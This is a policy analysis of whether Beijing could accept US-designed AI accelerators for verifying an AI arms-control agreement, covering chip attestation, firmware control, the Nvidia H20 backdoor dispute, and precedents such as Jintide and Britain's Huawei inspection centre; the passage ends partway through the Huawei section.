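# Whether Beijing could accept US-made hardware for verifying AI agreements

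## What an AI agreement would need to check, and what chips could do for it

Verification is how states that have signed an agreement check whether the others are keeping it. Inspectors have counted missiles and sealed nuclear material for decades, but an agreement between the United States and China to limit artificial intelligence (AI) would cover computations inside data centres, which are harder to count. These computations run on AI accelerators, chips built for training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Huawei's Ascend line. Some proposals would use security features inside the accelerators to produce the evidence for verification. American companies design most of these chips, and Beijing suspects that American chips contain backdoors, undisclosed functions that let someone other than the owner read from, track or control a device. Under these proposals, the Chinese government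 would have to rely on evidence from hardware it already distrusts.

Rivals still have a reason to want verification. Two states may both prefer mutual restraint to a race but race anyway, because each would be worst off holding back alone. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, compares this to the prisoner's dilemma and argues that good checks can make a deal workable. It cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which became possible after new ways of verifying missiles widened the range of realistic options. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), adds that if the danger is an AI system that escapes human control or helps terrorists build weapons, a state that holds back alone weakens its own industry and is still exposed to the other side's systems.

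Baker and colleagues borrow the terms *prover* and *verifier* from computer security. The prover operates a data centre and must show that it keeps the agreement, and the verifier checks the prover's claims. In a two-way agreement each state is both, so a government wants to see everything as verifier but fears, as prover, that whatever convinces the other side will also reveal its algorithms, its military work or its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Harack and colleagues consider this trade-off between transparency and security the central political challenge for some AI agreements.

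### Three rules and the evidence each would need

How much chips could help depends on the rule. One possible rule is a cap on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train one model. If *N* accelerators each sustain *r* operations a second for *t* seconds, the total is *N × r × t*. A US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report any system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*). If an accelerator sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, reaching 10²⁶ takes about 69 million chip-hours, or about 290 days on 10,000 chips and 29 days on 100,000.

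To check the cap, the verifier therefore has to know how many chips there are and check that no unexplained block of chip-hours is big enough to hide a forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that verification may have to cover quite small sites, because developers are learning to spread one training run over many data centres and a cheating state would have a strong incentive to do the same.

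A second possible rule would allow only models on an approved list. The verifier then needs evidence that a data centre is running a listed model, but the prover does not want to hand over the weights. The prover can instead use a *commitment*, a short fingerprint (or hash) that a standard mathematical function computes from a file of any size. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly rebuild the file from the fingerprint or construct a different file that matches it. The prover deposits the fingerprint when the model is approved, and the verifier later compares it with a fingerprint of whatever model the data centre has loaded. One difficulty is that every adjustment to the model, however harmless, produces a new fingerprint and so needs a new entry on the list. Another is that something trustworthy has to compute the fingerprint from the model that is actually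 running, not from some other file the prover supplies.

Hardware helps least with verifying a ban on specific uses of AI, such as designing weapons. The evidence would have to come from the models' inputs and outputs, which states guard most closely. Baker and colleagues describe methods that cover activity on the scale of thousands of chips over several months, but they concede that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military purposes. Harack and colleagues expect that five years of serious effort would make rules on data-centre computation verifiable, but they rate the prospects for regulating AI-enabled weapons as "limited" even then.

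Baker and colleagues divide verification of any rule on large-scale computing into four claims: the prover's chips really did the work it declares, that work complies with the rule, the known data centres did no other large-scale work, and no hidden data centres exist. A state that wants to cheat will exploit whichever claim is checked least well, so excellent evidence for three of them is of little use if the fourth is left unchecked. Chip features help mainly with the first three, because an accelerator that accurately records its own work does not help the verifier find a data centre it does not suspect exists.

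### How a chip remains under its maker's control

Firmware is the low-level software that runs a device's internal controllers, underneath the operating system and the user's programs. The buyer of a modern accelerator does not control which firmware it runs, because the chip's *root of trust*, the part that holds its secret keys, checks each piece of firmware for a valid digital signature. Only the holder of the matching secret *signing key* can produce that signature, and for an Nvidia chip the holder is Nvidia.

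Each Nvidia H100 has a unique identity key burned into fuses on its silicon during manufacture. Only one security processor on the chip has access to the key, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues). When the machine is switched on, another small security processor starts early and authenticates its own firmware. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs what happens next. Driver software on the host computer sends this processor the firmware for a larger controller, along with a hash, a public key and a signature, and the processor checks all of these before it lets the controller start. The controller then verifies and starts the processor that has access to the identity key. The researchers could not observe how it does this, because the step takes place entirely within the chip.

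The chip is now running approved firmware, but an outsider can't tell without *attestation*, a signed statement by the chip about its identity, firmware or running code. Before loading confidential data onto an H100, a customer requests a report. The chip gathers hashes of its firmware, adds its security settings, and signs the result with a key that traces back to its built-in identity. The customer's software compares the hashes with reference values and checks that the chip's certificate hasn't been revoked. If both checks pass, the customer sends the data. Nvidia itself provides the services this procedure relies on, including those that supply the reference values and confirm certificates.

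The maker thus keeps its influence over the chips after the sale. Whoever holds the signing key can change what the chips do by issuing new firmware that they will accept as genuine. Updates can also be irreversible. Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* warns that users of the secure mode who have moved to firmware version 1.8.0 for its Hopper chips, the H100's generation, cannot go back to version 1.7.1 or earlier. This still falls short of remote control, because a signed update changes nothing until someone installs it, and an owner who keeps a data centre off the internet can decline every one. But the owner cannot substitute its own firmware, and Gu, Valdez and colleagues found that most of the components behind the secure mode are closed to inspection. Baker and colleagues think it may be feasible to revoke the old keys and transfer the power to approve firmware from the vendor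 to a verifier whom the parties choose.

Nvidia built these security features for commercial customers who rent machines from a cloud company and trust Nvidia but not the cloud company. Nvidia's own account, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), therefore leaves sophisticated physical attacks out of scope. Under an arms-control agreement, the machine's operator would be a state with laboratories and years to take chips apart. The commercial design also assumes that Nvidia is honest, which Beijing disputes.

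Engineers could add *vendor-built mechanisms* to this foundation. These are verification features that the company selling a chip designs into it or its firmware. O'Gara and colleagues describe four such features. A chip could help produce reports on the size of a training run and the data used in it. It could show which other accelerators it is connected to. It could support *location verification*, which confirms roughly where a chip is, for instance from the time its signed replies take to reach known servers. And it could be subject to offline licensing, under which it works only while it holds a valid permit. Licensing differs from reporting because whoever issues the permits can stop the chip by withholding one. That is *remote disablement*, even if no command is ever sent to the chip, so a state could reasonably accept reporting but refuse licensing.

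### Inside the chip, beside it, or on foot

Evidence from inside the accelerator is the most detailed available. An accelerator could sign a certificate stating which code and data produced a given model, which other methods have to infer from outside. Aarne (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, proposes extending this from single components to a whole data centre by adding tamper-evident cameras and access controls that third parties could check. All of this depends on the security of the chip, however, and Baker and colleagues doubt that current accelerators or the next generation will prove robust. New firmware can fix some faults, but not those in the silicon. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

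The alternative is to leave the accelerators alone and put separate equipment next to them. A network tap copies the data passing through a cable without disturbing it. Sensors log power draw or temperature. A separate, secured set of computers can rerun a random sample of the declared work to see whether it gives the recorded result, a check called *recomputation*. Because these devices are simpler than an accelerator and do not have to be fast, two governments have a better chance of designing and examining them together. Harack and colleagues outline such a scheme, with narrow-purpose monitoring hardware in each data centre and one further data centre that both sides have verified.

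Such devices give less exact results. A power meter only estimates how hard a chip is working, and a modest violation could fall within the margin of error. A tap is useless on encrypted traffic unless the prover shares the key, and tapping every link between accelerators would mean redesigning some of the most advanced networking hardware in the data center. Narrowing the margin of error might require a device for each chip, and Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship between 1.5 and 2 million H100s in 2024 alone.

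Human inspectors can count chips, install cameras, compare serial numbers with the manufacturer's records and interview staff, all without new technology. Scher and Thiergart argue that such physical access can often replace technical methods that are not ready. One of their examples is restricting cables so that a group of 128 accelerators has fast links between its members but only a slow link to the outside. The group can still answer users' questions in text, but it cannot efficiently join a large distributed training run. An inspector could confirm this arrangement without seeing any code.

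People are also the best protection against hidden sites, because building and running one takes workers who might reveal it. By Baker and colleagues' count, OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 credited 287 contributors and Google's paper on Gemini credited 1,254. That protection will weaken if AI systems take over more of the engineering, and a determined state could confine the secret to a small group of vetted staff. Inspectors also can't tell which model a rack is running by looking at it. To check the approved list and the ban on uses, they would need equipment inside or beside the chips.

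### What it would mean for Beijing to "accept" American hardware

The question is whether the Chinese government could accept the use of US-designed accelerators to help check compliance with a specified rule. "Accept" can mean three quite different demands.

The mildest form of acceptance is to tolerate a feature in chips that Chinese companies buy. To some extent this has already happened. Nvidia's release notes list firmware for running confidential computing, the secure mode that attestation supports, on the H800 and H20, two models it made for the Chinese market. The H20 later became the subject of a dispute with Chinese regulators. To tolerate a feature, Beijing need only believe that it does no harm, and a wary owner can limit any harm by leaving the feature off, refusing updates and disconnecting the machines from outside networks.

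When Beijing is the verifier, it would have to rely on signed reports from American chips in American data centres. It would worry more about forgery than espionage, because Washington might compel the manufacturer to sign firmware that reports compliance whatever the chip is doing. Keeping Chinese data centres offline would not protect Beijing against such false reports. Washington would have much less reason to doubt a report from an American-made chip in China, and would worry chiefly about physical tampering. The same device would therefore give Beijing less assurance than Washington, even if the treaty treats them identically.

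The hardest demand on Beijing is to let American hardware report on China's own data centres. As the prover, Beijing would have to let information out, so it could not protect itself by sealing the machines off completely. It would have to believe that the reports contain only the agreed facts, even though the buildings may also serve its military and intelligence agencies. It could not simply alter the chips to reassure itself, because the reports would lose their value as evidence if Washington had not examined the changes. The reports would also cover only chips with the reporting feature, which excludes Huawei's Ascend chips in the same data centre unless Huawei adds an equivalent.

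## The case for Beijing's refusal, premise by premise

### The H20 dispute and what followed

Beijing's suspicion of American accelerators became a public dispute in 2025 over the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to stay within US export limits. Washington blocked sales of the H20 to China in April and lifted the block in mid-July. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator, summoned Nvidia. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the CAC told the company to explain the risks from "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20 and to submit supporting material.

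The CAC said that serious security problems in Nvidia's chips had recently come to light, but described none. It mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking and location features in exported chips, a reference to the proposed Chip Security Act. It also said that unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's "tracking and location" and "remote shutdown" technologies were already mature. Nvidia's ability to build these functions wouldn't establish that the H20 contains either one, and the CAC offered no evidence that it does. Nvidia denied the charge the same day. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) quotes a company spokesperson as saying that its chips have no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them."

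A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law. A formal cybersecurity review is more serious. The American memory-chip maker Micron failed one in May 2023, and some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove its products from their supply chains. The CAC had not opened such a review of Nvidia when it issued the summons. Even the Chinese experts who defended the summons spoke of risks "if validated", as Ma (2025) reported in *Zero tolerance for chips with security risks*.

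In mid-August the state news agency Xinhua broadened the charge from one chip to American policy in general. In the commentary *America turns chip trade into a surveillance game*, Zeng (2025) accused Washington of turning commercial hardware into a surveillance tool. Zeng quoted Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, who had called built-in kill switches "an open invitation for disaster", and cited reports that US authorities had hidden location trackers in server shipments they thought might be diverted to China. Those trackers are evidence that Washington will tamper with a shipment, but they were separate devices, placed in the packaging and sometimes inside the servers, and were not part of the chips.

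Chinese authorities then told companies in August to avoid the H20, particularly in projects linked to government or national security, and to justify choosing Nvidia over a local product. In September the CAC ordered ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China, and to cancel existing orders, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Tech Portal's *China bars domestic companies from buying Nvidia AI chips citing security risks* (2025). By then Nvidia had stopped making the H20, and about 700,000 chips intended for China lay idle, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban*.

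The dispute then moved to the H200, a more powerful chip of the same Hopper generation. In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy it. Each chip had to pass through the United States for inspection and a 25% duty, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. Beijing's response changed several times. In January 2026, during a visit by Nvidia's chief executive, it approved applications for more than 400,000 H200s, with conditions still to be settled, according to a Reuters report relayed in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Gains Pre-Market* (2026). By May, Washington had cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy the chip, but Nvidia had delivered none because the firms had pulled back after guidance from Beijing. The first deliveries came in August under case-by-case Chinese import licences, as James (2026) reported in *H200 AI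 GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

According to sources cited in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in November awaiting permission to enter the mainland, and several large internet companies had obtained roughly 10,000 each. On 17 November Nvidia announced that it was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China, and The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes that it gave no reason. Since then, both Nvidia's halt and Beijing's restrictions have kept Chinese imports of these chips low.

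### The argument for refusing

Buying a chip and relying on it to verify a treaty are different decisions, but the suspicion behind the summons extends naturally from one to the other. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Washington could compel or persuade an American vendor to add a hidden function to its chips.
2. The vendor has the technical means to do it.
3. China could not rule out that the vendor had done it.
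4. If Washington used the function in a crisis, China would lose more than the agreement is worth.

If all four hold, China should refuse any agreement that depends on American chips. It could still accept other kinds of verification.

### Whether Washington could enlist a vendor

American intelligence agencies have tampered with equipment through its supplier before. The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF reported in 2020 that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines, and had rigged the devices it sold to more than 100 governments. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry confirmed the core of the story later that year. Agencies can also tamper with equipment without the vendor's help. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), include an NSA account of its staff intercepting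 network equipment on its way to foreign customers, installing implants and sending it on.

These acts are proven and are the strongest part of Beijing's case, though neither is an exact parallel. Crypto AG was a small company owned by the agencies that used it, whereas Nvidia is a listed company with customers worldwide and a great deal to lose. The intercepted equipment was tampered with one parcel at a time, which would be hard to do secretly to hundreds of thousands of accelerators.

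The terms of the H200 sales make interception easier to imagine. The US rule of January 2026 requires third-party testing of the chips' performance and security in the US, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Beijing worries that the chips could acquire hidden vulnerabilities during this detour, according to a Reuters report cited in Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. No one has shown publicly that this happened, but a government that wanted Chinese buyers to trust the chips would not have chosen this route.

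Whether Washington could *compel* Nvidia is less clear. In 2016 a US magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would weaken the passcode protection on one locked iPhone. Apple contested the order, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way into the phone, so no higher court decided whether the government may force a company to write and sign code against its own customers. Washington can also pressure Nvidia without going to court. Nvidia needs export licences to sell advanced chips to China and several other countries, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, agreed to give the government a share of the revenue from its Chinese sales, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*.

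Nvidia, however, has a commercial reason not to build a backdoor, since proof of one could drive away customers everywhere. Reber's public attack on kill switches is consistent with the company not wanting to build them. This commercial interest makes voluntary cooperation less likely, but it offers less protection against a secret order or a request made during a war scare, when the company's managers might feel bound to help.

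The United States reasons about Chinese suppliers in much the same way. In 2012 the House Intelligence Committee urged American companies to avoid network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, and in 2022 US regulators stopped authorising new equipment from both. The main concern was that Beijing could influence the two firms, and a 2017 Chinese law that obliges organisations to assist intelligence work reinforced it. No public evidence has shown a deliberate backdoor in the equipment they sold to American networks. British reviewers found serious defects in Huawei's code but did not attribute them to the Chinese state.

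Reuters reported in May 2025 that American experts had found undocumented communication devices, including cellular radios, in some Chinese-made solar inverters and batteries. Such a radio could let someone bypass the owner's firewall. The finding goes beyond suspicion, but nobody has publicly shown that Chinese agencies installed the devices for sabotage or ever used them.

Washington has excluded Chinese equipment because of what a hostile government might make a vendor do, so it can hardly call the same reasoning frivolous when Beijing applies it to Nvidia. By that standard the first premise is plausible, and past American conduct supports it better than Nvidia's denial suggests. But it remains a judgement about what Washington might do with Nvidia, and does not establish that Washington has done it.

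### Whether the vendor has the means

Nvidia holds the firmware signing key, which settles much of the second premise. However, the evidence for the specific functions the CAC alleged varies from one function to another.

Nvidia has turned chip tracking into a product since the summons. On 30 November 2026 it announced that specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool for proving to American export inspectors which chips they have and where. The software collects readings such as power draw, temperature and network delay, signs them using the chip's built-in certificate and sends them to Nvidia's servers, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026).

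This software is substantially limited because the operator has to install it, and an owner who leaves it out or disconnects the machine sends Nvidia nothing. It therefore shows only that Nvidia can locate chips with the owner's consent. The tool already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, but it involves neither a satellite locator nor a remote switch in the chip, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *防走私！輝達加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*. The congressman Bill Foster, a physicist and a sponsor of the Chip Security Act, says Nvidia told him privately that it could locate its chips to curb smuggling into China, the Greek technology writer Βλαχάκης (2026) reports in *NVIDIA*. Smugglers would not willingly install tracking software, so if Foster means that Nvidia can find chips without the owner's help, this would be much closer to what the CAC alleged. However, one politician's account of a private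 conversation can't establish that Nvidia has this ability.

There is even less public evidence that the H20 can be shut down remotely. Engineers could build remote shutdown into future chips, for instance through the offline licensing that O'Gara and colleagues describe, but that is not evidence that the H20 has it. The CAC conflated what Nvidia could build with what it had built. The possibility alone may be enough for the argument against a treaty, because a treaty would last for years and the vendor could change the chips at any time in that period.

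### Whether China could rule it out

Taken literally, the third premise is true of almost any complex device. Ordinary testing can't prove that a chip with billions of transistors has no undeclared functions, and how much inspection could reduce that doubt is a separate technical question. Nvidia's denial can't prove it either, since a company that was hiding a function, or was under a secret order, would also deny it.

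Beijing also doesn't demand certainty elsewhere. Ten days before the summons, China's Ministry of State Security, its main civilian intelligence agency, warned the public that manufacturers could plant backdoors in foreign chips, devices and software and control them with special signals. The ministry has every reason to take that risk seriously, but its advice, translated by Geopolitechs, was to manage the risk according to how sensitive the work was. It said key posts that handle secrets could use Chinese chips and operating systems. More generally, it recommended installing patches, checking device logs and watching for abnormal traffic.

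The third premise therefore needs to be stricter and say that China cannot reduce the risk to a level it accepts for the kind of site in question. The ministry's own precautions may well suffice for a commercial data centre, but they may not for one that also serves the armed forces, because monitoring traffic can catch a chip that sends data out but not a dormant function triggered by a date or a particular input. An agreement would also make the precautions harder to apply, because a compromised chip could hide other information in the reports that had to leave the site. The premise is strongest where the treaty would cover sensitive sites and require regular communication with the outside.

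### Whether the loss would outweigh the agreement

The fourth premise compares quantities that nobody can measure well, but writing out the comparison shows what it depends on. Let *V* be the value of the agreement to China, compared with having none. Let *L* be the loss if Washington used a hidden function in a crisis, and *p* the probability that Washington has such a function that works and would use it. A first version of the premise is that *p × L* exceeds *V*.

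That version overstates the case for refusal, because China already runs large numbers of Nvidia chips and bears some of this risk with or without an agreement. What should count against the agreement is the risk it adds. If *Δp* is the increase in the probability and *L* stays the same, China should refuse when

*Δp × L > V*.

Suppose the loss would be fifty times the value of the agreement. Refusal is then the better choice only if the agreement raises the probability of that loss by more than two percentage points. An agreement that only required existing chips to sign occasional reports might add very little to the danger of a shutdown. One that required new American chips, compulsory firmware updates or a permanent connection would add more, and could also increase *L* by making China more dependent. A cautious government might refuse an agreement that is worth accepting on this simple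 average, because it carries a small chance of disaster. But if the agreement itself is meant to prevent a disaster, caution is also a reason to accept it.

The size of *L* depends on how much of China's computing would stop. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that smuggled Nvidia chips supplied about 22% of the country's AI computing and rented capacity abroad another 24%, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips*. Washington can cut off the rented share without a backdoor. Since 19 November 2026 it has required a licence for overseas data centres that provide Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power, and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI has reportedly abandoned a $150 million lease in Indonesia.

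Washington can already inflict part of the feared loss openly, with an export rule. Refusing the treaty would not remove this exposure, which weakens the argument against verification in particular. The exposure does give China more reason to use fewer American chips altogether. If Huawei and other Chinese makers take over more of the work, a shutdown of American chips would harm China less, and the fourth premise would weaken over time.

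The fourth premise could also hold without a shutdown. If Washington forged the compliance reports from its own data centres, China would restrain itself while its rival went ahead. *V* could then fall to zero or below, even if no chip in China ever failed. Replacing Nvidia's products at home wouldn't solve this problem, so it may be the more durable form of Beijing's objection in the long run.

### Security objection or industrial policy

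All this takes Beijing's stated worry at face value, but Beijing may have made the allegation because it was useful. It gave no public evidence, it wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, and it had been provoked. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had told CNBC that Washington allowed the H20 sales so that China would remain "addicted" to American technology, according to Quartz's *China questions Nvidia over fears of security risks with its H20 chip*. Nvidia had also been selling the H20 in China before the American ban in April. Between then and the summons, the news was about American policy, including a bill and a White House plan on location features. A regulator could reasonably react to such proposals, but they aren't evidence of a fault in the chip.

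The two motives would lead to different conduct. A regulator concerned with security would restrict chips according to how sensitive their use is, whether or not a Chinese substitute existed. It would tell the vendor what evidence or design changes might satisfy it, and relax the restriction when it got them. A government pursuing industrial policy would restrict imports only where domestic chips are good enough. It would tie permission to import to purchases of domestic chips, and might bargain over import volumes in trade talks.

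Some of the evidence points to a security motive. The guidance on the H20 was strictest for government and national-security projects, and the worry about the H200's detour through the United States is about a specific opportunity for tampering. More of the evidence points to industrial policy. Tom's Hardware reports that officials considered letting companies import H200s only if they also bought Chinese accelerators, which would not make the imported chips any safer. Beijing also approved hundreds of thousands of H200s within six months of the summons, although they belong to the same generation as the H20. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, attributes China's later reluctance over the H200 to its preference for building up its own chip industry, according to UA.News' *Nvidia stops sales of advanced AI chips in China*.

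The division between training and inference (running a finished model) is harder to interpret. In July 2026 officials reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training but should give priority to Chinese processors for inference. Industrial policy would explain this rule, because Nvidia's lead matters most in training. If Beijing feared espionage above all, it would be unlikely to reserve the suspect chips for developing its newest models. But a fear of shutdown could lead to the same rule, since a sudden failure of inference would interrupt services that people and businesses use, while a failed training run would mostly cause delay.

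Chinese buyers seem much less worried. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 cards, a less powerful Nvidia product, at a combined list price above $35 billion, according to sources cited in The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. These orders are weak evidence of the government's view, because companies short of computing power need not weigh the damage a national shutdown would do. The conduct of the Ministry of State Security is better evidence. Although it publicly warns about foreign backdoors, the ministry has a team that helps Chinese firms acquire or smuggle advanced chips, according to officials cited by Buckley and Barnes in *China’s spies set sights on AI chips years before Nvidia scandal*. It evidently considers the risk tolerable for some purposes.

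Beijing probably has both motives, and a fear of dependence is part of each. It will tolerate American chips where it needs them and can control their surroundings, but it wants to stop needing them. This purchasing record is poor evidence either that the H20 contains a backdoor or that Beijing would trust American chips in a treaty, where it would have much less control over their surroundings.

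Beijing's mixed motives matter in a negotiation because technical safeguards address only the security concern. A better-protected chip might satisfy the CAC's engineers, but not officials who want Huawei to have the market. To gauge which motive matters more, negotiators could offer a scheme that required no new purchases of American chips and ask Beijing which tests or controls would make the existing ones acceptable. A reply with specific conditions would suggest a security objection that better technical design might resolve. A flat refusal would be harder to interpret, since it could reflect industrial policy or a belief that no inspection is good enough.

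## Earlier cases in which distrusted technology was accepted on conditions

Governments sometimes accept foreign technology they distrust. Chinese authorities have several times allowed foreign security chips, processors and software into sensitive computers on conditions, and Britain did the same with Huawei's telecoms equipment. These cases show which safeguards governments asked for when they needed a product they feared, and how long those safeguards satisfied them.

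### Chinese cryptography in a foreign security chip

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small security chip in a computer. It holds secret keys, records fingerprints of the software that starts the machine, and can sign that record for others to check. This process, called attestation, works in much the same way in an Nvidia accelerator. The Trusted Computing Group, a consortium founded by companies including Intel, IBM and Microsoft, writes the TPM specification.

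Beijing probably feared that a foreign chip would hold a machine's keys and protect them with ciphers that Chinese experts had not approved. China developed its own counterpart, the Trusted Cryptography Module (TCM), and in November 2012 the state cryptography authority, State Cryptography Management, published a way to test such modules, *Trusted cryptography module interface compliance*. The Chinese algorithms are SM2 for signatures, SM3 for hashes and SM4 for encryption. In 2021 an independent specification, which the internet standards body IETF hosts but does not endorse, described them as "becoming mandatory in China".

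This policy did not rule out the foreign design. According to Lenovo's *TCM/TPM adapter replacement (for Chinese Mainland only)*, customers in mainland China cannot use a built-in TPM but can add a small card carrying either a TCM or a TPM. Lenovo gives no reason for the restriction.

The foreign standard also moved towards China's. TPM 1.2 fixed which algorithms a chip used, whereas TPM 2.0 lets manufacturers choose from a registry. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Algorithm Registry* (2023) includes all three Chinese algorithms, so a manufacturer can now build a TPM that uses Chinese cryptography. China still maintains its own standards. In December 2023 it replaced a 2012 specification with the State Cryptographic Administration's *Trusted computing functionality and interface specification of cryptographic support platform* (2023), which took effect in June 2024.

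Supporting the Chinese algorithms required little of the consortium, but it addressed only part of the concern. Because the algorithms are published, a laboratory can test whether a chip follows them, though that test cannot show whether the chip also keeps a second copy of the key for someone else.

### A Chinese monitor around Intel's cores

Jintide processors package Intel's cores with Tsinghua-designed chips that monitor the cores' behaviour. ServeTheHome's *Jintide Security Auditing Platform for Intel Xeon CPUs* describes the package as "an auditing mechanism for Intel CPUs". In 2016 Intel made a deal with Tsinghua University and the Chinese chip company Montage Technology that let Montage add Chinese security features to Intel's Xeon server processors and sell them in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *China gets Intel Xeon 6P Granite Rapids CPUs repackaged with added security*.

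In *Jintide*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2019) start from the position that nobody can prove a chip trustworthy, because a few extra logic gates or a slight change in how the factory treats the silicon could hide a function. They therefore ask only whether the processor behaves as its manual says while it is running.

Tracing chips record the processor's state at the start and end of a very short interval, along with everything that passes between the processor and its memory or other devices. A checking chip then replays the same instructions on a model of how the processor should behave and compares the results. It ignores harmless differences, such as an extra read from memory, and reports suspicious ones, such as an unexplained write. In one example, a hidden function in the processor saves one program's encryption key and later gives it to another program. The replay reveals this because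 it produces a different result.

Checking every instruction would slow the machine far too much, so Jintide takes samples. With one sample of 100 microseconds every ten seconds, the processor lost about 1% of its speed, and a single machine had a 0.002% chance of detecting an attack. Sampling a hundred times as often raised that chance to only 0.2% and cost almost 23% of the speed. Liu and colleagues rely on numbers instead. If 300,000 machines take the less frequent samples, the chance that at least one of them detects the attack is

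*1 − (1 − 0.00002)^300,000 ≈ 99.8%*.

This calculation assumes that the same attack occurs on every machine and that each machine has an independent chance of catching it. The method is a reasonable way to discover that a whole product line is stealing keys, but it offers little protection against a function aimed at one laboratory. It offers none against a dormant shutdown command, which would be detected only after it had done its damage. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that no general rule detects every attack.

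Control of Jintide is mostly Chinese. The package has its own root of trust, which can hold Intel's cores in reset while the machine starts, and server makers must use special memory modules available only from Montage, according to TechRadar's *Chinese CPU developer reveals new semi-custom Xeon 'Cascade Lake' processor*. But Intel still designs the cores, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactured the monitoring chips that Liu and colleagues presented.

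Montage has since launched a sixth generation based on a much newer Intel design, so the arrangement has survived years of trade conflict. Its prospects in government offices look worse, because Chinese purchasing rules introduced in 2023 require "safe and reliable" processors, and the approved list included only Chinese products, according to TechSpot. A Chinese monitor has kept Intel's cores on sale in China, but the state is still trying to replace them.

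### Windows with a Chinese majority partner

In 2014 Beijing banned Windows 8 from government purchases amid worries about security and American surveillance. Microsoft returned to this market through C&M Information Technologies (CMIT), a joint venture founded in 2016 with the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group. The Chinese partner held the majority stake, according to Tom's Hardware's *China reportedly orders state agencies to uninstall its government-only edition of Windows*.

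The venture's Windows 10 China Government Edition appeared in 2017. In *Announcing Windows 10 China Government Edition* (2017), Microsoft promised to remove features that officials did not need, such as the OneDrive file-storage service, and to let the government use its own encryption algorithms. The Chinese side could also manage updates and telemetry, the data about its operation that Windows normally sends to Microsoft. CMIT kept updates and activation inside China. China Customs and the city of Shanghai were among the first customers.

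These terms were generous on paper and addressed the obvious ways Microsoft could collect data or change the software from abroad. But the underlying code still came from Microsoft, and CMIT's control over delivery did not give it the knowledge or staff to develop Windows independently.

Few agencies seem to have been persuaded. According to TechSpot, Reuters reviewed six government procurement guides published between December 2023 and May 2026 and found that five recommended no Microsoft system. The sixth listed the special edition, subject to extra management requirements that the guide did not specify.

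In August 2026 the Ministry of State Security told some state-linked bodies to uninstall the Windows edition that CMIT planned to retire in February 2027. Unnamed sources cited in The Straits Times' *China removes Microsoft Windows at state users ahead of plan* attributed the order to data-security concerns. As in the H20 dispute, nobody publicly identified a flaw, and Microsoft said it knew of no security incident affecting the product.

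By then Chinese companies offered their own operating systems, and Microsoft had stopped supporting ordinary Windows 10 in most of the world. The order may reflect a real vulnerability, but the software's age and a long campaign to replace foreign products would be enough to explain it. Either way, local control allowed about nine years of limited use but did not lead to lasting trust.

### Britain's inspection of Huawei

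Britain faced the same problem with Chinese technology. BT chose Huawei as a supplier in 2005, and a parliamentary committee later criticised officials for failing to consult ministers about the contract, according to ITPro's *UK Government probes Huawei's dealings with BT*. The fear was that Beijing could use Huawei's position in the telephone network to spy on or disrupt it.

Huawei and the British government agreed to open a permanent inspection site, the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), in November 2010. Huawei owned it, but its staff needed the security clearance that Britain requires of its intelligence officers. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, decided which products the staff examined. An oversight board, chaired by the head of the NCSC with a Huawei executive as deputy, reported every year. Outside auditors checked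 that Huawei's headquarters did not interfere.

The inspectors could read Huawei's source code, the human-readable instructions from which software is built. This was much deeper access than ordinary customers get. RUSI's *The UK's New Way on Huawei* suggests that the access may have let Britain scrutinise Huawei more closely than any other supplier.

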